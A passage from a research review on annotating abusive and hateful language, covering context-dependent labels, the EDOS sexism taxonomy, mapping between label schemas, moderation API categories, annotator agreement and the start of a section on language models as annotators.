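The last two Twitter figures come from percentages in a later analysis, *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia, 2021). They make the conflict look smaller, because in both studies context changed the label of 3% to 4% of the apparently harmless posts to abusive. On Twitter, far more posts looked abusive without context, so far more could lose that label. Many of them contained swear words that turned out to be friendly or used for emphasis. The correlation between profanity and the abusive label fell from 0.77 to 0.39 once workers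 could read the thread.

Menini and colleagues also report that workers found a smaller share of tweets abusive in longer threads, falling from 12% with one earlier tweet to 6% with six or more. Part of the drop comes from the tweets themselves, because those from longer threads also looked less abusive when workers saw them alone (14% against 20%). But context also removed a larger share of the abusive labels in the long threads, 56% compared with 42%.

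Not every changed label is due to context. On Wikipedia, the two groups consisted of different people, who would have disagreed about some comments anyway. For Twitter, one of the researchers behind the later analysis read all 1,070 tweets whose label had changed, 13% of the total, and looked for the reason:

| Reason for the change | Share |
|---|---|
| readers needed the context | 55% |
| workers had misjudged the tweet alone | 21% |
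| workers misjudged it in context | 10% |
| unclear either way | 14% |

In one case in the third row, the writer calls the president "a disgusting excuse for a human". Workers found this toxic when they saw it alone but harmless when they saw it after tweets accusing him of sexual assault, perhaps because they sympathised. These judgements are one person's, but if they are right, context was really needed for about 7% of the tweets.

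Such percentages make context look less important than it is, because most posts are harmless with or without it. Of the 20 Wikipedia comments that at least one group found toxic, the groups agreed on only seven. Nouri and colleagues report that CAD's annotators considered context critical for a third of the abusive posts. One of those posts reads only "No u" and is part of a chain of replies that began with a homophobic insult.

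Annotators also have to read the context for it to help. When Pavlopoulos and colleagues showed more of the thread, workers tended to ignore all of it, so the team had to add a question about whether the parent comment was more or less toxic than the reply.

### Does context help a classifier?

Pavlopoulos and colleagues labelled another 20,000 comments, half of them in context, and found no consistent gain from giving classifiers the parent comment. BERT's chance of ranking a random toxic comment above a random harmless one was between 0.73 and 0.76 without the parent and between 0.73 and 0.75 with it. But only 151 of the comments labelled in context were toxic, or about 30 for each test, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

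In the Twitter study, BERT's macro-F1 was 0.893 when both annotators and model saw single tweets, and no higher than 0.766 when both saw the thread. The thread score remained much lower when the researchers gave both datasets the same number of abusive tweets. Because the labels changed along with the input, the gap doesn't show that context harmed the model. More likely, swearing predicts the single-tweet labels well and the thread labels badly, so the higher score partly reflects annotators and model both mistaking swearing for abuse.

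Nouri and colleagues had more success with CAD by preserving the structure of the thread. In their model, each comment is a node in a network, and information passes along the links between a comment and its replies. They kept only the comments that Reddit shows by default to someone replying, plus the chain of replies leading to the comment in question. The model did better than models that used the comment alone or treated the thread as one flat text, and it worked best when information could travel three links. Context can apparently help if the data contain enough posts that depend on it and the model represents who is answering whom.

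### COBRA Frames

A thread still doesn't show who the participants are. *COBRA Frames* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) extends *Social Bias Frames* with short descriptions of the situation, the speaker and the listener. In one of its examples, "your English is very good" is a compliment when a language teacher says it to a student, but it can be an insult when a white man says it to a non-white colleague, because it implies that non-white people are not native speakers.

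For each statement in its context, the frame has seven answers in free text:

- the speaker's intent
- the target group
- the difference in power between the speaker and the target or listener
- what the statement implies
- the target's or listener's emotional reaction
- the cognitive reaction, such as deciding to avoid a particular teacher
- the type of offence, if any

The frame therefore records intent and effect separately. If a manager tells a female applicant "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women", the frame could list defending merit-based hiring as the manager's intent and deciding not to apply again as the applicant's reaction.

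Language models wrote nearly all the text in the corpus's 32,582 frames. GPT-3 had produced the statements for an earlier dataset, and GPT-3.5 added the contexts and the answers. In a sample, at least two of three crowdworkers accepted 97% of the answers as likely, and all three accepted 84%. The answers are therefore plausible, but the listener reactions are a model's guesses rather than responses from actual listeners.

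To test whether models use the context, the team took real microaggressions and had GPT-3.5 write one offensive and one harmless context for each. They kept the 172 of 982 statements on which all three annotators agreed. They also trained versions of the language model Flan-T5 on the corpus. The last column below is calculated from the paper's accuracy and recall.

| Model | Accuracy | Harmless cases recognised |
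|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 3 billion parameters, no context | 50.0% | 28% |
| GPT-3.5, with context | 55.2% | 11% |
| Flan-T5, 3 billion parameters, with context | 66.5% | 34% |
| Flan-T5, 11 billion parameters, with context | 71.4% | 46% |

A model that cannot see the context must score 50.0%, because it gives both versions of a statement the same answer and only one can be right. The last column is more informative and shows that even the best model called more than half of the harmless cases offensive. GPT-3.5 found prejudice in statements whose context gave no reason for it. For example, it interpreted one remark as implying that people of colour are not usually articulate, although the context did not mention them. These errors may arise because all these models had learned from, or produced, a corpus built from statements already tagged as offensive.

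Context made less difference for ordinary statements from the corpus. All three raters accepted 75% of the answers from a model that used context and 67% of the answers from a model that never used it.

### Language models reading replies

Much newer models also misjudge harmless replies, and showing them the conversation doesn't necessarily help. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, compared seven large language models with crowd raters on comments from news sites. The raters had seen each comment without the surrounding conversation. On the full set of 1.25 million comments, Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from Anthropic, flagged as toxic 12% of the harmless comments without a "you" and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".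 Dadvar and colleagues had found that second-person pronouns help detect bullies, but people also say "you" when they are being helpful.

This mistake distorts what researchers conclude about conversations, because people say "you" more often deep in a thread. Second-person words appear in 23% of harmless comments that open a thread and 61% of those at least six replies down. Toxicity rises by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply according to Haiku's labels, but falls by 0.12 points according to the raters' labels. Rewriting "you" in the third person in a sample of the comments removed two-thirds of the false rise.

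Showing Haiku the parent comment increased the distortion among replies from 1.29 to 1.59 points per level. Some of that increase may be correct, since some replies are abusive only in context and the raters had no context. But the models also moved in the opposite direction from people on another measure, which compares how often toxic and harmless comments receive toxic replies. Raters who saw only the reply found toxic replies 2.48 times as common after a toxic comment as after a harmless one. The ratio was higher, at 3.36, for raters who also saw the parent, but it fell for every model when the parent was shown.

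### When the context is missing

Labelling in context requires the earlier posts, which are often no longer available. Menini and colleagues could retrieve only half of the 99,800 tweets in the original dataset, and only 8,018 had an earlier tweet to show. About 39% of the abusive tweets were still available, compared with 55% of the others, probably because users delete abusive posts and Twitter suspends accounts. Tsai and colleagues started with 201,000 search results and ended with 4,027 usable threads, because many had missing posts and strict filters removed others. Information about speakers is even scarcer, and Zhou and colleagues decline on ethical grounds to infer the demographic group of real authors.

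Annotators therefore need a rule for posts they cannot interpret, and any rule has drawbacks. AbuseEval's rule is to label such posts "not abusive". This avoids labelling friends who swear at each other as abusive, but a model trained on the labels learns to treat all such posts as harmless. A model that correctly recognises abuse by using the rest of the thread is then marked wrong. Van Hee and colleagues chose the opposite default for the author's role. If annotators can't tell whether an offensive post comes from a harasser or from a victim hitting back, they choose "harasser", which risks blaming victims. Anuchitanukul and colleagues removed the 155 tweets they found unclear from their experiments, but a moderator still has to decide what to do with unclear posts.

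A separate answer, such as "cannot tell without context", would at least let researchers count these posts. CAD comes close, because its annotators recorded when they needed the thread to decide. Nouri and colleagues used that record to compare models separately on posts that depend on context and posts that don't.

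## Fine-grained category trees and the problem of matching schemas

A category tree divides a broad class, such as abusive posts, into narrower and narrower types. Each level describes the kind of abuse in a post in more detail than the level above it, whereas OLID's three levels cover different things.

In *SemEval-2023 Task 10*, Kirk, Yin and colleagues (2023) built a fine-grained category tree for sexism and ran a contest on it called Explainable Detection of Online Sexism (EDOS). They argued that a bare label like "sexist" gives moderators little reason to trust a detector and gives users whose posts are removed little basis for an appeal.

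### Eleven kinds of sexism

EDOS defines sexist content as explicit or implicit abuse of women based on their gender, or on their gender combined with another characteristic such as race. Annotators first decide whether a post is sexist. If it is, they choose one of four categories and then a narrower type within it, which the paper calls a vector. The numbers in brackets are counts of training posts.

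| Category | Vectors |
|---|---|
| Threats, plans to harm and incitement (310) | threats of harm (56); incitement and encouragement of harm (254) |
| Derogation (1,590) | descriptive attacks (717); aggressive and emotive attacks (673); dehumanising attacks and overt sexual objectification (200) |
| Animosity (1,165) | casual use of gendered slurs and insults (637); immutable gender differences and stereotypes (417); backhanded compliments (64); condescending explanations or unwelcome advice (47) |
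| Prejudiced discussion (333) | supporting mistreatment of individual women (75); supporting systemic discrimination against women as a group (258) |

The team drafted the tree from earlier taxonomies and adjusted it after reading real posts. Half of the 20,000 posts came from Gab and half from 24 Reddit forums linked to the "manosphere", which includes incels and pick-up artists. Six sampling methods, some based on keywords and some on the scores of existing detectors, raised the share of sexist posts to 24%.

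Nineteen trained annotators, all of whom identified as women, labelled the posts, with three assigned to each. An expert decided if the three disagreed about whether a post was sexist, or if no two of them chose the same category or vector. The experts were two of the researchers and two of the most experienced annotators.

### What depth costs

Of the 14,000 training posts, 3,398 are sexist and only 47 are condescending explanations. At that rate, a team that wanted 1,000 examples of this category would have to label about 300,000 posts, even if it had first searched for posts likely to be sexist.

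Two later studies tried to make up for the shortage. Khan, Jhumka and Pergola (2025), in *Explaining Matters*, had GPT-4o write more examples of the five rarest vectors, using the vectors' definitions. Alajmi and Pergola (2025), in *When in Doubt, Consult*, trained a small model and passed the posts it classified with low confidence to larger models. A language model then debates each of these posts in several roles, such as linguist, psychologist and victim of sexism, and a second model decides. The table gives macro-F1 at each level.

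| System | Sexist or not | Four categories | Eleven vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing every class equally often | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Best baseline in the contest (DeBERTa) | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| Contest winners (a different team at each level) | 0.875 | 0.733 | 0.561 |
| Khan and colleagues, with examples written from definitions | 0.877 | 0.728 | 0.602 |
| Alajmi and Pergola, with debate | 0.921 | 0.742 | 0.590 |
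| GPT-5.2 with a simple prompt | 0.731 | 0.454 | 0.338 |

Some of the drop from left to right is unavoidable, because choosing among eleven classes is harder than choosing between two. But the lower levels are also easier in one way, since systems classified only posts already known to be sexist there.

Results for DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, show how much a lack of text lowers scores on the rare classes. Training it on two million unlabelled posts before the labelled ones made no difference to its score on the first question, but raised its score on the vectors from 0.15 to 0.32.

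Scores on the vectors also depend heavily on a few test posts, because macro-F1 weights each of the eleven vectors equally, however few posts it has. In the study by Alajmi and Pergola, the debate raised macro-F1 from 0.419 to 0.590. Two vectors, backhanded compliments and condescending explanations, account for 83% of that gain but only 32 of the 970 sexist test posts. The average F1 across the other nine vectors rose only from 0.475 to 0.510.

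F1 on backhanded compliments rose from 0.23 to 0.97, which is suspiciously good. Khan and colleagues report that annotators disagreed completely on 15 of those 18 posts, and that the same large models scored below 0.29 on the eleven vectors when asked directly. I would want somebody to repeat the experiment before treating the rare vectors as solved.

The shortage of examples can begin at the top of the tree. In *An Expert Annotated Dataset for the Detection of Online Misogyny*, Guest, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) also arranged types of misogyny in a hierarchy, which trained annotators applied to 6,567 Reddit posts and comments. Their baseline classified posts as misogynistic or not with an accuracy of 0.93 but an F1 of only 0.43. Given those scores, at most about a tenth of the test posts were misogynistic, which leaves very few for any class further down.

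### One post, one vector

Kirk and colleagues wanted their vectors to be mutually exclusive, so that no post fits two, and collectively exhaustive, so that every sexist post fits one. This is convenient, because a model can pick one answer from a list and the shares add up to 100%. But "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women" fits at least three vectors, each in a different category:

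- Descriptive attacks include negative generalisations about women's abilities.
- Gender stereotypes fit if the reader takes the sentence to mean that women are naturally less able.
- Support for systemic discrimination fits because the sentence defends hiring practices that leave women out. The paper's own example of this vector defends male leadership on the grounds that "corporations need to be efficiently run".

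The last seems the best choice, given how close the example is. But an annotator could make a good case for the first, and would then disagree with an annotator who chose the last about both the category and the vector.

The categories overlap because the tree divides posts on several grounds. Derogation is explicit and animosity is implicit or subtle, so the boundary between them is Waseem and colleagues' second axis. Prejudiced discussion depends instead on what the writer is arguing for. A writer can hint at a stereotype while defending discrimination, and the annotator then has to decide which matters more.

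The contest's best systems made mistakes on the same categories, often confusing descriptive attacks with gender stereotypes, and aggressive attacks with the casual use of slurs. The second pair differs in whether the writer meant to attack women, even though the team had decided not to base its categories on intent.

The researchers kept some definitions broad so that the list would cover every case without an "other" class. Most sexist jokes, for example, go under gender stereotypes, so a moderator who sees that label may be looking at a joke or a serious claim about women's brains.

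One remedy is to allow several labels per item. *AI Wizards at EXIST 2026* (2026) describes a contest on English and Spanish memes in which a sexist meme can belong to one or more of five categories. A separate label marks whether the meme promotes sexism or shows it to condemn it. Allowing several labels avoids the forced choice, but the categories can still be hard to detect. In *Beyond Binary Classification* (2026), language models did much worse at a similar task on videos than at deciding whether a video was sexist.

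### Classes with two parents

Another remedy is to let a class belong to more than one branch. *A Hierarchically-Labeled Portuguese Hate Speech Dataset* (Fortuna, Rocha da Silva and colleagues, 2019) divides hate speech into 81 classes by target. "Fat women" is under both "women" and "fat people", and a tweet in that class also counts as sexism and as hate based on the body. Strictly speaking, this makes the structure a graph rather than a tree. The researchers chose this structure because hatred of fat women may have its own vocabulary, which neither parent class would capture.

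This structure handles rare classes well. Of the 5,668 tweets, 1,228 are hateful, and 22 of the classes contain only one tweet. No model could learn "homeless women" from one example, but that tweet still helps a model learn "women" and "sexism". The structure works only if annotators apply it consistently. The published counts include 26 tweets against trans women but only 14 in the parent class for trans people, so some tweets evidently were not given the broader label.

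One researcher read all the tweets, created classes as new targets appeared, and labelled everything. A second annotator labelled 500 tweets, and the two annotators' agreement had a kappa of 0.72 overall but 0.57 on whether a tweet was hateful at all. By class, kappa ranged from 0.88 for lesbians to 0.28 for "ugly women". Student volunteers who only had to choose between "hate" and "no hate" had reached a kappa of 0.17. They had much less training, so the comparison doesn't show that 81 classes are easier to apply than two.

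The team trained a detector only on the students' yes-or-no labels, and it reached an F1 of 0.72. They did not test whether a model could use the finer classes.

The graph also divides hate speech by the group attacked, whereas EDOS covers only attacks on women and divides them by how the women are attacked. The graph would record that the sentence about hiring attacks women, but not the form of the attack. The two datasets could complement each other, but a researcher combining them could match them only on the broad class "sexism".

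### Do equal names mean similar texts?

Kirk and colleagues ran into this problem while building EDOS. To find posts for annotation, they trained a classifier on seven earlier datasets about sexism or misogyny. The categories did not match, so the team discarded the finer distinctions, kept only each dataset's top-level label, and treated "sexist" and "misogynist" as the same. The classifier reached a macro-F1 of 0.80, which was good enough for finding posts.

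Even treating two top-level labels as equivalent may be a mistake. Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020), in *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?*, compared classes from six datasets, including those of Waseem and Hovy, Davidson and colleagues, and HatEval. They gave classes with similar definitions a common name, then represented each message as the average of its word embeddings and each class as the average of its messages. A small distance between two classes means their messages use similar vocabulary.

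Some labels matched fairly well across datasets. Davidson and colleagues' "hate speech" was close to HatEval's and to "identity hate" in a large set of Wikipedia comments, though further from Waseem and Hovy's. The labels for abusive behaviour in general matched badly. "Toxicity" in the Wikipedia comments was not close to "aggression" in Kumar and colleagues' data. Waseem and Hovy's "sexism" was also closer to that "toxicity" class than to "misogyny" in a dataset built to study it.

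The researchers conclude that differing definitions make most of the datasets incompatible. But differences in topic could also produce the distances they measured. Many of Waseem and Hovy's sexist tweets are about a cooking show, which would set them apart from other sexist tweets even under the same definition. Wikipedia editors arguing about an article also write differently from people on Twitter. The tweets that appear in both of Waseem's datasets are better evidence, because their labels agreed only slightly better than chance even though the texts were identical.

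In a second experiment, Fortuna and colleagues ran the Perspective API on the same classes. It had a higher F1 on Davidson and colleagues' hateful and offensive tweets than on the toxic Wikipedia comments, even though Perspective's developers had published the Wikipedia dataset. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because 83% of the tweets in Davidson and colleagues' dataset are hateful or offensive. A detector that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.91 on the tweet dataset, but less than 0.2 on the Wikipedia comments.

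Their advice to future teams is sensible even if one doubts the experiments. It includes reusing existing categories where possible, justifying any new category with clear examples, and showing how it relates to the existing ones.

### Fitting 18 datasets into one taxonomy

Hosseini Moghaddam and colleagues tried to build a common schema by reviewing the 119 labels used in 18 English datasets. Their schema has 5 categories, 17 dimensions and 100 possible answers, which they call characteristics.

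The taxonomy is faceted, which means it describes a text along several independent dimensions. These include whether the text is a reply, whom it targets, how intense and how direct it is, and which themes it concerns. A text can have only one answer within a dimension, but gender, race and religion are separate dimensions, so abuse of East Asian women can count under both race and gender. Each theme also has the answers "unspecified" and "irrelevant", so every text has an answer.

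Before mapping the old labels, the researchers put them into a common form:

- They split a label that combined two characteristics into two labels.
- They merged labels that a dataset repeated in different branches, such as CAD's "derogation", which appears under both identities and affiliations.
- They used the majority vote where a dataset listed each annotator's answer.
- They turned numerical scores into yes or no, with the cut-off at the middle of the range.

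They then read each label's definition and some labelled examples, and looked for the most specific class in the taxonomy that fitted. If none did, they added one. They continued until they had worked through all 18 datasets and were finding nothing new.

Four measures describe how well the old labels and the new classes fit together:

| Measure | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | share of old labels that have a class | 0.99 |
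| Laconicity | share of old labels that have no more than one class | 1 |
| Soundness | share of classes that have an old label | 0.96 |
| Lucidity | share of classes that never receive two labels from the same dataset | 0.85 |

Lucidity is lowest partly because the taxonomy is deliberately coarse in places. The ten questions in Measuring Hate Speech, for instance, overlap so much that several fall into the same class.

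High scores were almost guaranteed, because the researchers built the taxonomy from the same labels they tested it on and could add a class whenever a label had none. A fairer test would use datasets that played no part in the design. EDOS was not among the 18 datasets, and its vector for condescending explanations has no obvious place in the taxonomy, since "derogation" and "animosity" both describe something more hostile.

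The measures also don't show whether people can apply the classes, and the team left user studies to later work. The team compared every pair of classes for overlap and found only one doubtful case, but annotators may well find more.

### What a mapping cannot recover

Researchers can merge narrow labels into a broad one without reading the posts again, but to split a broad label they need information that the label doesn't contain. No rule can convert Waseem and Hovy's "sexism" label into one of EDOS's eleven vectors, because the original annotators never made those distinctions. Caselli and colleagues had to reread OLID's offensive tweets to find out which were explicit.

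Labels for harmless posts are also hard to match across schemas. In EDOS, "not sexist" includes 2,098 posts that most annotators had flagged as abuse of some other target, about 14% of the class. Mapping "not sexist" to "not abusive" would therefore train a model to treat racist posts as harmless. Users can correct this in EDOS because the dataset includes the flag, which a dataset annotated only for sexism would lack.

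Counter speech poses the same problem less obviously. CAD labels it non-abusive even when it is hateful, while Hosseini Moghaddam and colleagues count hateful replies as abuse whatever provoked them. CAD's label doesn't show which replies were hateful, so someone would have to read them to find out. The team had this difficulty with the only two labels it could not map, both from a dataset of replies to counter speech.

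A mapping can also hide the fact that schemas define the same label differently. "Animosity" means implicit abuse in CAD and implicit or subtle sexism in EDOS, but in the new taxonomy it means hostile accusations and blame, which are often explicit. If CAD's label maps to the class of the same name, as seems likely, the combined class will contain both polite insinuations and open attacks.

For these reasons, a mapping is most reliable for broad questions, such as whether a post attacks a religious group. For narrower questions, relabelling a sample under the new schema would at least show how often the mapping is wrong.

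### What deployed categories keep

Moderation tools used outside research have far fewer classes for abuse. In 2020, the Perspective API offered scores for toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attacks, insults, profanity and threats. OpenAI's moderation service has 13 categories, according to *OpenAI Moderation*, a guide from Mozilla.ai, but most of them cover other subjects, such as self-harm and sexual content. Four deal with abusive language:

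| | Without threats | With violence or serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Any target | harassment | harassment/threatening |
| Protected groups | hate | hate/threatening |

OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers* limits its hate category to hateful content based on race, gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability status or caste. Hateful content about other groups, such as chess players, counts as harassment. Contempt for a political party would therefore be harassment too, so the split between hate and harassment roughly matches CAD's distinction between identities and affiliations.

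The service's four categories therefore give some information about the target and distinguish two levels of severity. None of them records which group a post attacks, whether the abuse is explicit, or what it implies. Harassment covers "any target", so the label doesn't distinguish an insult to one person from an insult to a crowd.

OpenAI's categories can overlap, so a post can count as both hate and harassment, whereas EDOS forces a choice between categories. OpenAI's *Moderations*, the reference page for the service, lists a separate true-or-false answer for each category, along with scores and an overall flag.

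OpenAI's developer guide, *Moderation*, shows the same categories applied to the inputs and outputs of GPT-5.6. It advises starting with the overall flag and then using the categories and scores for tasks such as sending posts to human reviewers. If the service flagged the sentence about hiring women as hate, a reviewer would still have to work out that the target is women and that the sentence implies they are less qualified.

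## Who labels, and how agreement changes with each layer

A layered schema replaces one broad judgement with several narrower ones. In most datasets that report agreement separately for each question, annotators agree less about a post's target or explicitness than about whether it is abusive, even though the narrower judgements ought to be easier to make.

### Agreement within one dataset

*ParsHate* (Bokaei, Magdy and Webber, 2026) gives an unusually complete set of figures. Three native Persian speakers each labelled the same 10,000 tweets from 2013 to 2022. They first decided whether a tweet was hateful. If it was, they marked whether the hate was explicit or implicit, which of seven kinds of target it attacked, whether the tweet named the target or only implied it, and which words carried the hate. For implicit hate, they also chose a strategy, such as sarcasm. "We shouldn't lower our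 standards to hire more women" would probably count as implicit hate with an explicit target.

| Question | Final labels | Fleiss' kappa | Estimated raw agreement | Second annotator repeats the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it hateful? | 31% hateful | 0.69 | 87% | 79% ("hateful") |
| Which kind of target? | 76% politics | 0.60 | 84% | |
| Is the target implied? | 35% implied | 0.58 | 81% | 73% ("implied") |
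| Is the hate implicit? | 7% implicit | 0.51 | 94% | 54% ("implicit") |

The last two columns are estimates calculated from kappa and the final labels. They assume that the annotators used each label about as often as it appears in the final data. Bokaei and colleagues do not specify whether the lower three kappas cover only hateful tweets, but the estimates assume they do. If a label's share is p, the chance that a second annotator repeats it is p + κ(1 − p).

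Implicitness has the lowest kappa, although raw agreement is high because 93% of the hateful tweets are explicit. When one annotator calls a hateful tweet implicit, another would agree only slightly more than half the time.

Rarity explains only part of this. References to culture or history are the most common strategy, found in 48% of the implicit tweets, but have the lowest kappa, 0.43. Kappa is 0.55 for sarcasm and figurative language and 0.58 for other indirect strategies, although both are less common. Most disagreements about references arose because some annotators recognised an allusion and others did not. One tweet mocks "Hassan the 'key-maker'", which makes sense only to readers who remember that former president Hassan Rouhani used a key as a campaign symbol. All three annotators were women aged 25 to 35 with graduate degrees who had lived in Iran for over twenty years, so a more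 varied team might well have disagreed more.

Disagreements also accumulate across the questions. If they were independent, a second annotator would repeat all four answers for only about half of the tweets that the first had called hateful (0.79 × 0.84 × 0.81 × 0.94 ≈ 0.5). The true share is probably higher, because the same difficult tweets tend to cause disagreement at every question. Still, filtering the data by several labels at once relies on a less reproducible judgement than any single kappa suggests.

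### Which questions hold up

How far agreement falls seems to depend on what the further question asks. The table compares answers within single datasets, using kappa or alpha.

| Study | Is it abusive, hateful or toxic? | Further question |
|---|---|---|
| Atil and colleagues | 0.56 | target group: 0.66 |
| Bokaei and colleagues | 0.69 | kind of target: 0.60 |
| Zaghouani and Biswas | 0.86 | targets: 0.71 |
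| Bokaei and colleagues | 0.69 | implicit or explicit: 0.51 |
| Sanguinetti and colleagues | 0.45 | intensity: 0.21 |
| Vargas and colleagues | 0.75 | level of offensiveness: 0.47 |

Annotators agree nearly as well about whom a post targets as about whether it is abusive, except when they must choose between an individual and a group, as in OLID. In Social Bias Frames, the two agreement scores were almost equal. Annotators agree much less about severity, though plain kappa exaggerates the drop. A post often names the group it is about, but readers have to judge its severity and implications for themselves.

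### Why kappas from different datasets cannot be ranked

Kappa depends on how common hateful posts are as well as on how accurate the annotators are, so the middle column of that table doesn't show that the Italian annotators were the worst. Suppose two annotators each recognise 85% of hateful posts and wrongly flag 5% of the others, and that their mistakes are independent. Their kappa is 0.65 if 31% of the posts are hateful, as in ParsHate, but 0.27 if 3% are.

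Agreement also depends on the mix of easy and hard posts. Bokaei and colleagues drew half of their tweets at random and the other half evenly across the scores of a hate speech classifier, which brought in both obvious and borderline cases. A dataset containing only slurs and small talk will produce a high kappa with hardly any instructions. Annotators who have discussed 250 practice tweets, as the three in this study had, will also agree more than strangers recruited online.

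Kappas are easier to compare when different people label the same posts, or when the same people answer different questions about those posts. Even then, the comparison depends on whether the researchers wanted their annotators to agree.

### One rule or many opinions

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive from descriptive annotation. In prescriptive annotation, everyone applies the same rule from the guidelines, so a disagreement means that someone misapplied the rule or that the rule is unclear. In descriptive annotation, people give their own views and their differences are part of the data, so a low kappa is not a fault in itself, but it can't distinguish different beliefs from carelessness.

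To show the contrast, the team randomly split 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 tweets from the dataset of Davidson and colleagues as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| whether the post meets the criteria, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
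| the same question, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

These kappas can be ranked because every group labeled the same posts. The figures also imply that the less common answer made up between 17% and 21% of the labels in every group, so its rarity cannot explain the gap between the kappas. Giving people a short definition did not improve agreement, much as Ross and colleagues had found with German tweets. People who were given a definition disagreed about the same posts as people who were asked for their personal opinion, which suggests that both groups were giving their personal opinions.

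The experiment shows that detailed guidelines can make annotators consistent, but not that the guidelines were right, since annotators could apply a bad rule just as consistently. Whoever writes the rule decides whose view of hate speech the dataset contains, and Röttger and colleagues warn that minority views may go unheard at that stage. They also think the worst outcome is to choose neither aim, because the labels then represent neither a clear rule nor a meaningful range of opinion.

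*ParsHate* and EDOS are prescriptive throughout, but a layered schema can be prescriptive for some questions and descriptive for others. Whether a post names a religious group or threatens violence suits a prescriptive rule, because widely differing answers would mostly be mistakes. How offensive a post is, or how its target would feel, suits the descriptive aim, because a majority vote would discard the differences in judgment that the question is meant to capture. Severity could be labeled under either aim, depending on the purpose. A platform deciding what to remove needs a rule, while researchers studying harm need to know how people differ. The Rasch model is a compromise that keeps everyone's ratings but adjusts for how strict each person is.

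Implied meaning fits neither aim well. If an annotator has never heard of Rouhani's key, a stricter rule won't help, and their label isn't an opinion worth recording. A note explaining the background would help more.

### Whose opinions?

Descriptive labels depend on who gives them. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States to rate 15 posts for offensiveness and racism, without giving them a definition. Five posts were prejudiced against Black people, five were in African American English and five contained swearing. Participants then answered questions about their beliefs.

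Annotators' beliefs were strongly related to their ratings of the anti-Black posts. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated the posts as less offensive (correlation −0.51), as did those who thought that offensive speech should be free (−0.39) and conservatives (−0.37). People who considered hate speech harmful rated them as more offensive (0.45). The annotator's race mattered less. On a five-point scale of offensiveness, Black participants rated these posts 3.85 on average and white participants 3.59, and the two groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of racism.

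The correlation with racist beliefs arises partly because the scale and the posts overlap. The scale measures, among other things, whether people deny that racial inequality exists, and one of the five posts asserts that anti-Black racism "isn't that big of a deal". People who agree with a statement are unlikely to rate it as racist. The finding is no less relevant to a dataset, because people with such beliefs do label posts, and a researcher who never asks about their beliefs has no way to notice.

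Five hand-picked posts are also a narrow basis for conclusions. In a second study, closer to ordinary annotation, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six ratings per post. Annotators with more racist beliefs again tended to give anti-Black posts lower ratings, but fewer of the other relationships were statistically significant. More conservative annotators were also more likely to rate African American English as toxic, so the same person can be lenient about one kind of post and strict about another.

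A demographically balanced group of annotators may therefore still have an unbalanced range of beliefs. Detailed rules might reduce the influence of those beliefs, as hints about dialect did in the earlier experiment by Sap and other colleagues, but this study did not test that.

### Settling questions before annotation starts

Another way to split a hard question is to take parts of it away from the annotators. Khurana and colleagues (2022), in *Hate Speech Criteria*, propose that researchers settle five matters in advance:

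- which groups count as targets
- whether it matters if a group is socially dominant
- whether it matters who the writer is
- what kind of negative reference to the group the text must contain
- what consequences the text must have or risk having

If a team decides beforehand that political parties don't count, for example, annotators don't have to decide for themselves how to label insults to conservatives. Researchers can also leave a criterion open on purpose. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) recommends strict guidelines for content moderation and a looser definition, with fewer criteria, for descriptive work.

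This kind of splitting is more likely to make labels reliable than adding further questions, because it leaves annotators with less to decide. The experiment by Röttger and colleagues fits that view, although their detailed guidelines differed from the short definition in too many ways to credit any one feature. Splitting also has limits. Khurana and colleagues point out that experts can disagree even in criminal law, where the definitions are stricter than in any dataset.

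Annotators also need to be able to apply the rules. Before building EDOS, Kirk and colleagues tested crowdworkers and trained annotators on the same 200 posts, whose correct labels they already knew. By majority vote, the crowdworkers recognised 96% of the sexist posts but also labelled 96% of the other posts sexist. On the 57 sexist posts, they chose the right one of four categories 28% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, and the right one of eleven vectors 14% of the time. The trained annotators were right about 96% of the posts at the top level (sexist or not), 84% at the second (category) and 72% at the third (vector).

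Training probably had less effect than these figures suggest. Kirk and colleagues hired only people who had passed a screening test of 200 posts, and if the figures come from those same posts, the trained group was bound to do well. Even this selected and trained group did worse with each level.

In *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), Kern and colleagues varied how questions about hate speech and offensive language were laid out on the screen, and found that both the labels and the models trained on them changed. Two teams using the same definitions could therefore produce different datasets if one showed the questions together and the other showed them separately.

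### The cost of another question

In a hierarchical schema, all the extra questions are about the hateful posts. Based on the final labels, each of ParsHate's annotators read about 3,100 hateful tweets. For each one, they answered at least three more questions and reread the text to mark the hateful words. Bokaei and colleagues warned them about the content beforehand and let them take breaks or drop out.

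The people best placed to judge abuse may also be those it affects most. Kirk and colleagues chose women to label sexism, and seven of the twelve who answered a survey had been targets of sexism online. The team kept in touch with the annotators through a group chat and asked them afterwards how the work had affected them, and most felt well supported.

Descriptive questions require more annotators. Röttger and colleagues estimate that capturing a representative range of beliefs about a single post would take dozens or even hundreds of annotators. A team with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between asking a few people many questions and asking many people one or two.

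### Language models as annotators

Language models don't get upset and can answer any number of questions. But researchers have to choose a model and write a prompt, and those choices can lead to a wrong conclusion. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They call it "LLM hacking", whether or not it is deliberate.

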